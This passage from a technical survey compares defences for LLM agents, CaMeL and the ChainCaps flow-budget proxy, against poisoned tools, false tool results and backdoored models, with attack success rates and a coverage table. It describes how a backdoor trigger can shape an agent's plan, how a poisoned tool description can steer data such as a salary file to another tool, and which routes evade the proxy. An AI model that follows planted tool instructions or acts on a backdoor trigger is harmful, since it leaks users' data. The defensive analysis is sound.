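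A policy could still stop the salary file from reaching the calendar, but only if someone had written one that covers this case. The 0% rates for multi-CaMeL were measured on attacks in tool results, so they aren't evidence that it resists tool poisoning.

CaMeL also assumes an honest planning model. If a backdoor's trigger is in the user's request, or is a type of task such as translation, the planning model will encounter it and can write the harmful call into the program. If the trigger is in a web page or search result, the planning model never sees it, so it can't add a call in response. The reading model could still see the trigger and return a false value, particularly if the same model both plans and reads, as in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests. These conclusions are inferred from CaMeL's design, since AgentDojo has no backdoored models to test them with.

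Policies could limit the harm here too, but they depend on correct labels. Besides the bug in the normal mode, Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a trusted label on a value that hostile data indirectly influenced.

### ChainCaps and permissions that shrink

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model read untrusted data but restricts where information can go afterwards. It is aimed at tool calls that are each permitted but cause harm in combination. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a salary file, summarise documents and send email, but it shouldn't email a summary of the salaries to an outsider.

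ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, so neither needs modification. It gives each piece of data a budget, which is the set of places the data may still go. When tool t combines the inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the new budget is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Here B is a budget and Pass(t) is the largest budget that the tool's output may have. The symbol ∩ means that a destination stays in the new budget only if it is in every set.

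Suppose the salary file may go only to the user's screen, while a public news article may go to the screen, to email or to the calendar. A summary of both may go only to the screen. If the poisoned description then leads the agent to put the summary in a calendar event, the proxy blocks the call. Each step can only remove destinations, so no sequence of tools can add one that any of the sources prohibited. An exception requires a signed token that works once, for one specific request.

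The proxy can't determine which parts of the model's context influenced its output, so it also keeps a budget for the context as a whole. Once the agent has read the salary file, this budget can cause the proxy to block an unrelated email. Resetting the budget between tasks reduced the rate of mistaken blocks on difficult harmless tasks from 45% to 20%.

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, running each three times per model.

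| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |

Without ChainCaps, every model completed all the harmless tasks. The proxy added a median of only 0.13 milliseconds to each tool call. The remaining attacks mostly used routes that the proxy couldn't fully monitor, such as writing a script to run later. The researchers designed the tasks and focused on harmful combinations of tools, so the rates don't show how often such attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

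The larger burden is writing a manifest for every tool that specifies where its data comes from, where it can send data and how much its output may do. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the manifests, 90.9% when the manifests were based on a checklist, and only 27.3% when they were naive. With the naive manifests, the agent also completed only half of the harmless tasks. A company with hundreds of tools would have to write the manifests carefully and keep them up to date.

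ChainCaps also assumes the manifests are accurate and nobody has compromised the tool servers. It can stop a deceived agent from giving the salary file to the calendar tool, but it can't detect the tool's own code opening the file directly. Jiang and colleagues recommend reviewing or sandboxing tools that might be malicious.

### Which defence stops which attack

Checking descriptions, pinning versions and verifying signatures can keep some malicious tools away from the agent. The defences in the table apply when a malicious tool or a backdoored model is already in use. The ratings are based on how each defence works and assume it is configured correctly.

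| Defence | Poisoned documentation | Malicious code | False results | Backdoored model | Harm within granted permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions on tool calls | Limits: blocks calls the task doesn't need | Untouched | Limits the actions they can lead to | Limits: blocks calls the task doesn't need | Untouched |
| Separate credentials for each tool | Untouched | Limits the accounts it can reach | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
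| A sandbox for each tool | Untouched | Blocks access to files outside the sandbox | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Restricted network access | Limits where data can go | Limits where data can go | Untouched | Limits where data can go | Untouched |
| User approval | Limits, if the user notices | Untouched | Limits, if the user notices | Limits, if the user notices | Limits, if the user notices |
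| CaMeL with policies | Limits: policies apply, but the text can shape the plan | Untouched | Blocks new steps; limits the use of false values | Limits: a trigger in the request can shape the plan | Untouched |
| ChainCaps | Blocks prohibited transfers that it can see | Untouched | Limits: blocks prohibited transfers, but not false answers | Blocks prohibited transfers that it can see | Untouched |

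Some combinations of defences cover much more than any single defence. For example, running the calendar's code in a sandbox and using ChainCaps for the agent's calls would block both of the attacker's routes to the salary file.

Most defences that limit the damage enforce the permissions that the user or developer chose, so they do not prevent harm done within those permissions. A malicious calendar tool with permission to manage the user's events can still copy every appointment to its developer, or delete them all. If a backdoored agent sends a contract clause to the attacker's translation tool, a policy that allows translation tools will permit the call. Granting access to one event instead of the whole calendar would reduce the possible harm, but the calendar tool must still receive that event to do its job, and could copy it to its developer.
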